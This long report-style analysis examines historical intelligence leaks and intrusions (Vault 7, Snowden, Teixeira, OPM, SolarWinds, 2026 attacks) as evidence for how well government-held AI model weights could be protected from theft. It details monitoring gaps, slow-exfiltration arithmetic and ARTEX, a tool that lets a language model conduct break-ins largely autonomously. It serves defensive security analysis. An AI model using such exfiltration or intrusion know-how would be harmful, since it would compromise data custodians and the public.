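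Judge Jesse Furman sentenced Schulte on 1 February 2024 to 40 years for all of these crimes, though Newsday reported that most of the term was for the leak. Prosecutors had asked for life. Neumeister reported in *Ex-CIA computer engineer gets 40 years in prison* that Furman refused partly because Schulte had been held in harsh conditions. According to the Reporters Committee, the sentence was the longest to date for disclosing national defence information outside traditional spying.

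Prosecutors said his motive was revenge for how the CIA had treated him. That makes the warning signs look more serious than they may have seemed in April 2016, when managers were dealing with an angry employee who had broken a rule about permissions. Most such employees presumably steal nothing. But his colleagues had already decided they could not trust him as an administrator, and he remained in a vault with a working connection to DevLAN. The CIA task force blamed poor communication between managers, personnel staff, medical staff and security officers. It also found that the agency regularly reviewed people with special computer privileges on its main office network, but not on systems like DevLAN.

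### A loss the agency could not measure

The CIA task force estimated that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. Some press reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's Security as "Woefully Lax"*, gave the upper figure as 32 terabytes, but it is 34 in the original document. The agency could not narrow this nearly 190-fold range because DevLAN had no monitoring to show what anyone had copied.

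The true figure is probably towards the lower end. In the post quoted on Schneier's blog, emptywheel wrote that the trial evidence showed Schulte checking the transfer of about one terabyte in early May, shortly before he wiped his drives. A leading model's weights are in the same size range, so they are not too large for one person to carry out.

The CIA did not notice the theft in the 321 days before WikiLeaks' first release. When it found out, staff stopped using DevLAN that day and the FBI began confiscating the computers. Weber called the effect on the agency's work "crippling". Staff had to check which operations were at risk and rebuild many of their tools. CCI had not planned how to limit the damage if tools became public. Prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

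The task force's most important conclusion was that if someone had stolen the files for a hostile state and nobody had published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's mission systems, the computers that operational units manage for themselves. The CIA was therefore slow to discover the theft even in a fairly favourable case, in which the thief's partner, WikiLeaks, wanted publicity.

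### The Gold folder

One large store of files on DevLAN seems to have stayed secret. When developers finished a tool, a separate configuration management team put the final program, its source code and its manuals in a folder called Gold. The CIA task force judged with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the Gold folder, although it believed WikiLeaks had everything in Confluence and Stash.

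The task force gave three reasons: Gold was better protected, its size of several terabytes made it harder to take out, and WikiLeaks had published older tools from Stash when Gold contained newer versions that were easier to use. The third reason is an inference from what WikiLeaks chose to release, and it cannot rule out a theft of Gold by someone else. Gold was the official collection of the CIA's finished tools, not a special vault for its most sensitive ones, and WikiLeaks already had source code for some of the finished tools from Stash.

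Custody explains the difference better than the air gap, the guards or the lack of user monitoring on the network, because Gold and the lost programs shared all three. The people who wrote the tools handed them to another team for safekeeping, and even Weber, an administrator of Confluence and Stash, did not believe he had access to Gold. Developers also had little reason to open Gold, whereas they needed Stash all the time. Gold's size may have helped too, but Schulte had already copied an archive that was probably about a terabyte, and copying several terabytes would only have taken more drives or more time.

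### Did CCI put speed before security?

The CIA task force concluded that CCI had "prioritized building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". The trial evidence supports this. Developers ran important servers because a support branch was understaffed, and they saw this work as a distraction from their deadlines. In an October 2015 email listing the services that most needed a new home, Weber explained that "the pitchforks come out when they go down". Nobody complained that Confluence's backups were too easy to copy, although users complained at once if it stopped working.

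But the CIA as a whole was also at fault. DevLAN was officially accredited and met every agency requirement at the time of the theft, because the CIA did not require user activity monitoring on mission systems. No single officer had the power to ensure that all the agency's systems were secure. The task force wrote that the CIA had moved too slowly after breaches at other agencies, the best known being Snowden's, and blamed spending choices and cultural resistance. A slower and more careful CCI might have added its own protections, but it could have followed all the rules and still lost the archive. Accreditation is therefore weak evidence that a government's copy of a model is safe, unless the requirements address theft by administrators.

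It is unclear how far the CIA has corrected this. Wyden complained in 2020 that little had improved, according to The Hill's *Newly unclassified report finds CIA security failures led to massive 2017 breach*. But the questions listed in FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* were mostly about other problems, such as forged emails and weak logins. An agency could fix all of them and still have a network like DevLAN. The CIA's spokesman declined to comment on the findings.

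A unit that only asks a model questions is in a better position than CCI was. Its staff never need to open the weights file, so the weights are more like the finished tools in Gold than the working code in Stash. But a finished tool can sit in a folder until someone asks for it, while weights have to be loaded onto the computer that runs the model, where administrators can usually read them. The unit would also face pressure to keep the service running, as CCI did.

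The resemblance to DevLAN is much closer if the unit trains the model further on its own data. Its engineers then need the weights every day, and they will probably save and back up many versions. A laboratory could give custody of those files to people who neither use nor train the model, as CCI did with Gold. That requires enough qualified support staff, which CCI did not have for Confluence and Stash.

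## Cleared insiders who carried documents out: Snowden, Teixeira and later cases

Schulte held a top secret clearance when he copied the CIA's tools, and so did Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira when they took the documents in the best-known leaks of US intelligence. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance may see a particular secret only if their job requires it.

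The rule is hard to apply to people who maintain computers. Administrators have to open, move and back up files they have no reason to read, so their normal work can look much like theft. Edward Snowden administered computer systems for the NSA, and Jack Teixeira repaired workstations for the Massachusetts Air National Guard.

### How Snowden collected the files

Snowden moved to Hawaii in March 2012 to work for Dell as an administrator at an NSA site. The fullest official account of what he did there is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden and relied on officials who had read other people's interviews with his colleagues. The public version leaves out much of the passage on his methods, but their outline is clear enough, and none of them required advanced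 skills.

Snowden began with wget and DownThemAll, two ordinary programs for downloading many files at once, which the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He gave them lists of internal web addresses, and where a site's pages were numbered, he wrote a short script to fetch them in order. Later he used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. The committee also found that he had asked several colleagues for their login details so he could reach files his own account could not open. One of those colleagues lost their clearance and resigned. He has denied tricking colleagues into giving him their passwords.

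Snowden first saved the material on his own network drive. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed how large the drive had become and asked about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job. His work did require moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying triggered no alerts for abnormal traffic.

Snowden then had to get the files off the network. NSA Hawaii was replacing desktop computers with terminals that had no storage, but in late August 2012 he asked for a full desktop computer that ran a virtual one. These machines were common at the site, so he needed no special approval. The committee called the arrangement a loophole but did not publicly explain how he used it. It concluded that a few simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took, such as disabling removable media on the computers of people who did not need it. In March 2013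 he moved to a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where his desk had no such machine. He drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove more documents.

In May Snowden told his supervisor that he needed medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the Guardian published the first of the documents.

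Snowden's background checks missed several warnings. He had clashed repeatedly with his managers at the CIA, where he worked until 2009. The NSA looked him up in the agencies' shared clearance database before a new entry was added to his record. The CIA refused him access to its information in 2010 because of that entry, but by 2012 he was working on NSA systems again. During a routine reinvestigation in 2011, investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

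### The figure of 1.5 million documents

By the committee's count, Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, not including 374,000 blank ones from an Army message system. By August 2016, the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 percent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500.

It is doubtful that Snowden took all 1.5 million documents. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA at the time of the leak, told the Australian Financial Review in 2014 that the agency could accurately count what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded, but not what he had taken. Snowden told Wired the same year that he had taken far fewer documents than officials claimed.

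The date Snowden began taking documents is also in dispute. The committee dated his first mass downloads to 12 July 2012, a few weeks after a manager had reprimanded him over an angry email. Snowden had said his breaking point was an intelligence chief's testimony to Congress in March 2013, and the committee treated the earlier date as proof that this was untrue. According to emptywheel's *Working Thread*, Snowden's answer is that in July he was moving files from Maryland to Hawaii as part of his job. Even with the NSA's logs, it is hard for outsiders to determine when the theft began.

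The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016) says that members voted unanimously for the report, so it was not a partisan document. But it was careless about Snowden's life, saying that he had never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Barton Gellman, a journalist to whom Snowden had given documents, wrote in a rebuttal on Common Dreams (2016) that he had seen the official test report and the diploma number. Such mistakes do not undermine the NSA's technical reconstruction of the theft, but they suggest that the committee tended to resolve doubts against Snowden. The figure of 1.5 million is best treated as an upper estimate of what he collected. Outsiders do not seem able to say how much of it he carried out.

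### What the NSA changed

From June 2013 the NSA drew up 40 measures, called Secure-the-Net, to prevent another such theft. One was two-person access, which requires a second authorised person to be present when someone enters a data centre. Others were meant to reduce the number of people with special privileges and to monitor those people more closely. The House committee directed the agency to apply a two-person rule to its most privileged administrators. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40.

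Auditors then checked seven of these measures and found that the NSA had carried out two, partly carried out two more and failed to carry out the other three effectively. Their report, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until a freedom-of-information request led to the release of a redacted version in 2017 (Government Executive, 2017).

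| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New model for administrators, with tiers of access | Done |
| Count of administrators across the agency | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres | Partly done; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites visited |
| Second proof of identity for administrators at login | Partly done; some high-risk users did not need it |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively done |
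| Fewer privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Fewer people allowed to move data with removable media | Not done; the number rose |

The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users shows how an agency can report progress it has not made. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. In 2013 they took privileges away from some users, made them reapply and reported the measure complete. The number then grew steadily. The list of people allowed to use removable media was also corrupted in the months before the leak. Officials asked everyone to reapply, received fewer applications than their own unsupported estimate of the old total, and counted the difference as a reduction.

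The NSA replied that it was proud of how much it had done in a short time, and that no measure could remove the risk entirely. The agency had some reason to act before it had a full plan, because it did not know whether someone else was already copying files. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General had picked the seven measures it thought most important for controlling insiders, so the other 33 may have gone better, but these seven would matter most for a file of model weights. The audit appeared two days after the FBI arrested Harold Martin, who had been taking NSA files home throughout the reforms. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency was still not applying two-person access properly in its data centres and equipment rooms.

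### Teixeira and the Discord leaks

Teixeira joined the Air National Guard in 2019 and received a top secret clearance in 2021, at 19. He maintained the classified workstations of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis base on Cape Cod. His account let him open intelligence reports on the agencies' shared top secret network, even though he was not an analyst. Snowden had copied documents from two networks, including this one.

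From early 2022, Teixeira posted secrets to small groups on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* dates the first posts to January, while the Air Force inspector general put them in February. At first he typed out what he had read. According to an FBI affidavit, he then became afraid of being caught copying text at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. He ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his job and posted images of hundreds of classified documents.

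His colleagues saw some of this. In September 2022 a sergeant noticed him taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop. In October, after being ordered again to stop his "deep dives" into such material, he went to an intelligence briefing and asked unusually specific questions. On 30 January 2023 another sergeant saw him reading intelligence he did not need for his work. The inspector general found that there had been as many as four such occasions and that at least three people in his chain of supervision knew of at least one.

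A few members of Teixeira's unit knew more about his conduct than the rest and deliberately withheld some of it from security officials, because they thought the officials might overreact. The inspector general believed that a proper report would probably have led to limits on Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) lists this deliberate silence and the unit's poor security culture as the main contributing factors. There was no evidence that any supervisor knew he was posting documents online.

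The unit had also made the need-to-know rule hard to enforce. It invited support staff to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the work they supported, which made Teixeira's interest seem less strange. On night shifts he could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what people printed. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* also blamed a habit of treating access to a system as permission to read everything on it.

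Other Discord users copied his images to larger groups, and the images then spread to Telegram and Twitter. The US defence secretary first heard of the leak on 6 April 2023, and the FBI arrested Teixeira a week later. Government logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents in February and had searched a classified network for the word "leak" on 6 April. Nobody had acted on the records needed to catch him, although they had existed for months.

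The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people and relieved the wing's commander, and other units took over the intelligence group's mission. The Air Force promised to enforce need-to-know rules more strictly, clarify duties to report worrying behaviour and improve physical security. In November 2024 a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

### Two leakers in support jobs

| | Snowden | Teixeira |
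|---|---|---|
| Motive | By his own account, to expose mass surveillance | To impress friends online |
| Privileges | System administrator, then analyst; colleagues' logins, according to the House committee | Ordinary user of a top secret network through a computer support job |
| Method | Automated downloads, then removable media | Searches by hand, then typing, printing and photographs |
| Volume | Up to about 1.5 million documents | Hundreds of documents |
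| Time before the custodian noticed | About 11 months, on the committee's dates | About 14 months |
| What revealed the leak | The documents appeared in newspapers | The images spread across social media |

Teixeira's leak went undetected for longer than Snowden's, although it came almost a decade into the reforms. Most of the NSA's new measures did not cover someone like him, because they applied to administrators and to bulk copying on the agency's own networks, while he worked for a different organisation and mostly read reports one at a time. His case is therefore weak evidence of whether those measures work where an agency applies them, but it shows that material from the most secure site on a shared network can leak from the least secure one.

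In both cases a colleague noticed something odd many months before the leak became public. Snowden's colleague accepted a plausible answer, and Teixeira's supervisors handled the matter within the unit. An agency can install better monitoring fairly quickly, but it takes longer to persuade people to report a workmate who they think is just careless or too curious. A laboratory holding model weights might have only a handful of administrators, who would know each other well and might be even slower to report one another.

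### Leaking on principle

Snowden's defenders have a strong case on the first document he made public, a secret court order that required Verizon to give the NSA records of its American customers' calls. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that collecting such records in bulk went beyond anything Congress had authorised. Congress ended the programme the following month, and in 2020 a second appeals court also found it unlawful. Judges in ordinary courts had little chance to reach that conclusion while the programme was secret.

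The House committee answered that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to Americans' privacy, and that Snowden had never complained through official channels. Snowden said he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this and argued that the law would have protected him, although it conceded in its own report that the main whistleblower statute did not explicitly forbid reprisals. A person could reasonably believe that Snowden was right to expose the telephone programme but wrong to copy everything within reach.

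Snowden's apparent sincerity matters more to an estimate of leak risk than whether he was right. Background checks look for debts, foreign ties and secrets that could make someone a target for blackmail, and an employee who objects on principle may have none of these. The committee told officials to consider whether finding potential leakers requires different information from finding spies. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who objected to US drone strikes, also gave classified documents about them to a reporter. He was sentenced to 45 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*.

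An employee who objected to how a government was using an AI model would probably leak instructions, logs or policy papers rather than the model's weights. Those documents would reveal the misuse much more clearly, and a newspaper could print them. Publishing the weights would also give everyone the model, which an employee worried about its dangers would be unlikely to want.

The employee might instead object to one government having sole use of a powerful model, and would then want to release the weights themselves. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1944. He later explained that he had feared what might follow from an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Many people in computing believe that powerful software should be open to all, and some of them are qualified to run a government's AI servers.

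Motive also affects how the risk changes over time. Employees get into financial trouble more or less independently of each other, but a war or a scandal can turn several of them against their employer in the same month. Assuming a constant annual leak rate would therefore understate the risk when the government's use of AI is bitterly controversial and overstate it in calmer periods.

### Cases since the reforms

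On 17 October 2024, Asif Rahman, who had worked for the CIA since 2016, disclosed top secret documents about Israel's preparations to strike Iran. He had printed them at work, carried them home and photographed them, and they soon appeared on Telegram. Agence France-Presse's *37 months in prison for ex-CIA analyst who leaked docs* (2025) reported that the FBI arrested him in Cambodia in November. He pleaded guilty on 17 January 2025. Investigators traced the documents to him much faster than they could have in Snowden's time, but according to court papers he had been taking documents home since the spring without being stopped.

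Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, and worked in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might leak secrets. The FBI began investigating him in March 2025 after a tip that he had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, according to Mallin (2025), in *Intelligence agency IT specialist charged with attempting to provide classified information*. An undercover agent then posed as that government's representative. Laatsch copied intelligence onto a notepad at his desk, hid the pages in his clothes and left the information for the agent to collect. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He had become disillusioned with the US administration. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with clearances,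 repeated a Washington Post report that the country was Germany.

As far as the public record shows, the division's own monitoring did not expose Laatsch. Someone outside the division told the FBI, and the case might have gone differently if he had approached a government that wanted the material. His job is also relevant to the reforms, because closer monitoring creates new jobs for people who know what the monitors look for. Williams, who could see all the logs on Trenchant's secure network, had the same advantage.

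In January 2026, US prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor's system administrator in Maryland, with keeping classified documents. They said he had taken screenshots of intelligence reports, pasted them into ordinary documents and printed them. His employer's system had stored copies of what he printed, so investigators could see the contents. Teixeira's night shift had no such monitoring. If the charges are right, the monitoring helped build a case against Perez-Lugones but did not prevent him from taking the pages home.

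Rahman and Laatsch both carried information out on paper, and prosecutors say Perez-Lugones did too. Paper gets around controls on removable media, but it is useless for stealing a model. A page of text holds about three kilobytes, so the 500-gigabyte version of a trillion-weight model would fill roughly 170 million pages. These cases show that vetting still fails, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone could get a file that large out of a secure building.

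Hasaan Arshad's theft in Britain is closer to what a thief of model weights would have to do. Arshad was a computer science student near the end of a year's placement at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. On 24 August 2022 he took his work phone into a top secret area, connected it to a workstation and copied files onto it. At home he moved them to a hard drive attached to his own computer. Police arrested him about a month later. He said he had acted out of curiosity and had wanted to continue a project he was working on. Prosecutors did not allege he had passed the files to anyone. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison for this and for separate offences involving indecent images of children.

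GCHQ has not said publicly how it found out. A month is a short detection lag compared with the other cases, and Arshad published nothing that would have given him away, so an internal check may have caught him. If so, it came too late to stop the files from leaving the building. GCHQ's rules forbade him to bring the phone in, but he was still able to connect it to the workstation.

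## Intrusions into agency networks: the OPM breach and the attacks of 2026

Outsiders cannot walk out of a secure building with files, the way Arshad did at GCHQ, so they usually have to break in over the internet. Agencies' unclassified networks are easier targets because they connect to the internet, while classified networks are normally kept separate from it. The best-documented intrusion of this kind was at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, in 2014 and 2015. In autumn 2026, intruders reached systems at several more US agencies and in the Canadian government, in some cases using AI. As far as the public record shows, all of these systems were unclassified.

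### What OPM held

OPM kept the personnel files of civilian federal employees. At the time it also carried out most of the government's background investigations for security clearances. Applicants filled in a form of more than 100 pages that asked about their relatives, foreign contacts, past homes, debts, drug use and mental health. Investigators then interviewed people who knew them and added the findings to the file. OPM stored these files on unclassified systems, although many of the people investigated had access to highly classified information.

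A foreign intelligence service could search such files for people with both useful access and a weakness, such as heavy debts. It could also use the files to identify spies. The CIA ran its own background checks, so an American diplomat with no file at OPM might be a CIA officer. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

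The intruders took background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The intruders also took personnel files on 4.2 million current and former employees. The two groups overlapped, so the total was about 22.1 million. OPM first estimated that they took 1.1 million sets of fingerprints, then raised the figure to 5.6 million in September 2015.

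### The intruder OPM watched and the one it missed

The fullest public account is *The OPM Data Breach*, a September 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee. On 20 March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security warned OPM that someone was taking data from its network. The intruder had been active since at least November 2013. OPM and Homeland Security decided to watch the intruder before acting, because an intruder who notices a partial clean-up can hide in whatever the defenders have missed.

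They watched the intruder for two months. The committee's staff found that the intruder had copied manuals and other documents about OPM's computer systems, including the system for background investigations. OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, described these documents as outdated, but the committee's staff thought they would have helped a later attacker find the files. In May the intruder began recording what database administrators typed. OPM decided the intruder was too close to the background files and expelled it on 27 May in an operation OPM staff called the "Big Bang".

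By then a second intruder was already in OPM's network. On 7 May 2014 the intruder had logged in with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a backdoor. OPM did not notice, and the Big Bang did not remove this intruder's access. The intruder copied the background investigation files in July and August, then moved to an Interior Department data centre that held OPM's personnel files, copied those in December, and took the fingerprints in early 2015. The committee's staff thought the two intruders had probably coordinated.

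In July 2014, after the New York Times revealed the first intrusion, OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told a television station that the agency had lost no information. She presumably believed this, but the second intruder was copying background files that summer.

OPM discovered the second intrusion on 15 April 2015, when a contractor's engineer noticed encrypted traffic to opmsecurity.org. The site did not belong to OPM and was registered to "Steve Rogers", the name of Captain America's alter ego. The program sending the traffic was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use. By then the intruder had been inside the network for more than eleven months, and about nine months had passed since the theft of the background files.

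US officials blamed China, though slowly and without much published evidence. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015, but the Obama administration never made a formal accusation. Attorney General William Barr blamed China openly in 2020. The Chinese government denied responsibility and said it had arrested criminals for the theft. The choice of target supports the US view, and so does the fact that nobody seems to have found the data for sale, since a criminal would probably have tried to sell it.

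### The weaknesses that mattered

The most important weakness was the lack of multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Federal employees already carried smart cards that could provide it, but an audit in late 2014 found that none of OPM's 47 major applications required one. If every login had required a card, the KeyPoint password alone would not have worked. The intruder might still have found another way in, for example by taking over a computer after its owner had logged in, but that is harder and leaves more traces.

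Eleven of the 47 systems were also running without a valid authorisation, a senior official's formal decision that a system is secure enough to use. Two of the eleven were support systems on which most of OPM's other systems ran. A missing authorisation is a bad sign, although it does not itself let anybody in. The review before an authorisation is an agency's main chance to find problems such as weak logins, and OPM's inspector general had warned about such problems for years. Having an authorisation proves little about a system's security, as the CIA's DevLAN showed.

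OPM also had trouble detecting intruders on its own network. Another department told it about the first intruder, and it found the second only after installing better detection tools. Its decision to watch the first intruder was reasonable, but the close monitoring did not help it detect the second.

### The agency's defence and the partisan dispute

Archuleta told Congress that she had inherited systems that were decades old, some too old to support encryption, and that OPM had found the breach because of tools installed under her modernisation plan. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, testified that encryption would not have helped because the intruder had valid credentials, so the system would have decrypted the files for the intruder. Archuleta resigned in July 2015, the day after she announced the loss of the background records. When the committee's report came out the next year,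 OPM's acting director, Beth Cobert, disagreed with many parts of it and thought it did not reflect the agency's progress since the breach.

The committee's Republicans, led by Jason Chaffetz, concluded that OPM could have prevented the theft and that its leaders were to blame. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat, did not endorse the report. In a separate memo, he argued that it contained factual errors and said too little about contractors. He pointed to the intruder's use of KeyPoint's credentials and to a breach at USIS, another company that did background checks. The parties also disagreed over whether OPM had misled Congress about CyTech, a company that found malware while demonstrating its product at the agency.

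Cummings was right that the report focused heavily on OPM's leaders, but the two explanations are compatible, because a contractor lost control of a password and the agency accepted it without requiring any other proof of identity. Neither party disputed the basic order of events, so the timeline is more reliable than the committee's judgements about individuals.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Starks (2026), in *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*, reported that the criminal group ShinyHunters defaced the FBI's recruitment website in September 2026 and claimed to have stolen sensitive information on agents and applicants. The FBI confirmed that it was investigating. Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*, reported that several arrests followed, but the group's own claim is still the only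 source for the size of the theft.

On 20 November CNN reported a hack of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database in which police across the country look up warrants, fugitives and missing people. Sources dated the hack to the day before. On 24 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, confirmed an active investigation but gave no details. It is unclear whether the intruders copied anything or changed records. *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes a former FBI official who worried that false information could reach officers during encounters with the public.

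In the same week, Greig reported, a cyberattack forced the Agriculture Department to take offline several systems for paying farmers. It is not clear whether the attackers took data.

The case closest to classified secrets became public on 24 November. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed a New York Times report that hackers had breached a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) use to analyse public and commercial information. The CIA formally declined to comment, but Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quoted unnamed officials from both agencies as saying the incident had not affected classified systems.

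On the same day, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, disclosed that an intruder had gained access to a "limited subset" of its systems. Investigators had no evidence of a breach of the database that holds the suspicious transaction reports FinCEN collects from banks, or of a database of company owners, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026).

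Canada gave the most specific account of its losses. On 25 November its foreign ministry discovered a breach of the online system that companies use to apply for export permits. 95.5 WSB's *Canada confirms government data stolen in cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that about 125,000 documents were involved and that the ministry had notified about 4,600 people and organisations. The defence minister confirmed that attackers had stolen data from government networks. The authorities have not identified the attackers.

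Starks's article on the CIA breach also listed an intrusion at the NSA that autumn. But according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, the NSA said only that some internal systems had failed during scheduled maintenance. Without better evidence, that incident should not count as a breach.

It is also hard to tell how much intrusions have increased overall. Patel said that they were down 36% under President Trump, based on the FBI's caseload. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches in the past month than a year earlier. Both figures could be correct, because the FBI's caseload covers a longer period and depends on which cases the bureau opens. The companies' figure is probably the better guide to November.

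### Where attackers used AI

Reports link AI tools to two of the six incidents. The New York Times and Nextgov reported that the intruders in the CIA and ODNI system had used ARTEX, a free Chinese-made program that lets a language model carry out much of a break-in by itself. In Canada, Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the attackers appeared to have used AI-enabled tools, but did not name any. Attackers may also have used AI in the other four incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, said in December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at those agencies. It would not say how many agencies were affected.

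ARTEX's Chinese origin is poor evidence about who attacked the CIA, because anyone can download it. Criminals have used it against South Korean banks, and Microsoft has seen evidence that Chinese state-backed groups use it too. Its developer withdrew it on 8 October, with little effect. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers.

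These tools have so far made attackers faster without giving them new methods. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) said that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. People still choose the targets, according to the FBI. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) found that the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before but let attackers try more targets and more ways in. Its recommendations included multi-factor login, which OPM had lacked twelve years earlier.

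Speed matters most after the attacker gets in. OPM could watch its first intruder for two months because that intruder worked slowly, but an agency that did the same now might lose everything on the first day. Constantin (2026) reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically. Automatic containment would also suit a server that holds model weights, because cutting it off for an hour would do little harm compared with losing the file.

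### From unclassified networks to classified ones

An intruder who takes over an unclassified network does not gain access to a classified one, because the two are normally not connected. The OPM breach and the 2026 incidents are therefore direct evidence only about weights on unclassified systems. Some government copies may be on such systems for a time, as o3's weights apparently were at Los Alamos.

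The size of the file would be a weak defence there. Sending out two terabytes evenly over eleven months, the time OPM's second intruder went unnoticed, would need only about half a megabit per second, less than many video calls use. A faster theft would be easier to notice, but only if someone was watching the traffic.

The danger to classified systems is mostly indirect. OPM handled most clearance investigations, so the stolen files probably contain details such as the debts and family troubles of many of the people who ran classified networks in 2015. A spy service that could not break into a weapons laboratory's network could use the files to look for an administrator to bribe or blackmail. The files are now more than a decade old, but some of those people still have access. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that analysts' searches in the CIA and ODNI system could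 also reveal the agencies' priorities and blind spots.

The separation between networks can also fail. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive, and that the code had spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. He did not say whether the agency had obtained any secrets. Even if a program gets in this way, it is much harder to get a terabyte out than a few documents on flash drives that people happen to carry between networks.

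No government has reported a breach of a classified network in the autumn 2026 attacks. This is some evidence that separating classified networks from the internet works, because the same agencies lost control of unclassified systems within weeks of each other. But governments have reasons to keep a classified breach secret, and Archuleta's statement in 2014 shows that an agency can sincerely deny a theft while it is happening. Classified systems also have flaws, as the Mythos tests reportedly showed, so their separation from the internet probably protects them more than the quality of their software does.

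## Intrusions through suppliers and cloud services: SolarWinds and Storm-0558

The intruder who took OPM's background files started with one contractor employee's password, which gave access to only one agency's network. An attacker who controls a supplier's product can enter many customers' networks at once, and each customer sees only software or logins from a company it already trusts. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers entered many networks through an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials.

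### How the SolarWinds update worked

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that monitors an organisation's servers and network devices. Orion needs wide access to do this, and many federal agencies used it. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites SolarWinds' chief executive as saying that intruders entered the company's own network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

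The intruders targeted SolarWinds' build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished product. They installed a program there that replaced a source file with an altered version containing a backdoor whenever the company built Orion. SolarWinds then signed the update with its digital certificate, as usual. Customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong, because it was genuine.

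Customers began installing the update in March 2020, and SolarWinds later estimated that up to 18,000 had done so. The backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting the operators over the internet, and it hid the name of the victim's network in the address it looked up. The operators went no further with most customers, but on the networks they chose, they installed more programs and took over administrators' accounts. In some cases they also stole the certificate the organisation used to sign its login passes, which let them read its cloud email without a password.

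In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said that the intruders had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The agencies included the Treasury and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. Brandon Wales, then acting director of CISA, told the Wall Street Journal that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and that the intruders had also guessed passwords and exploited badly configured cloud accounts.

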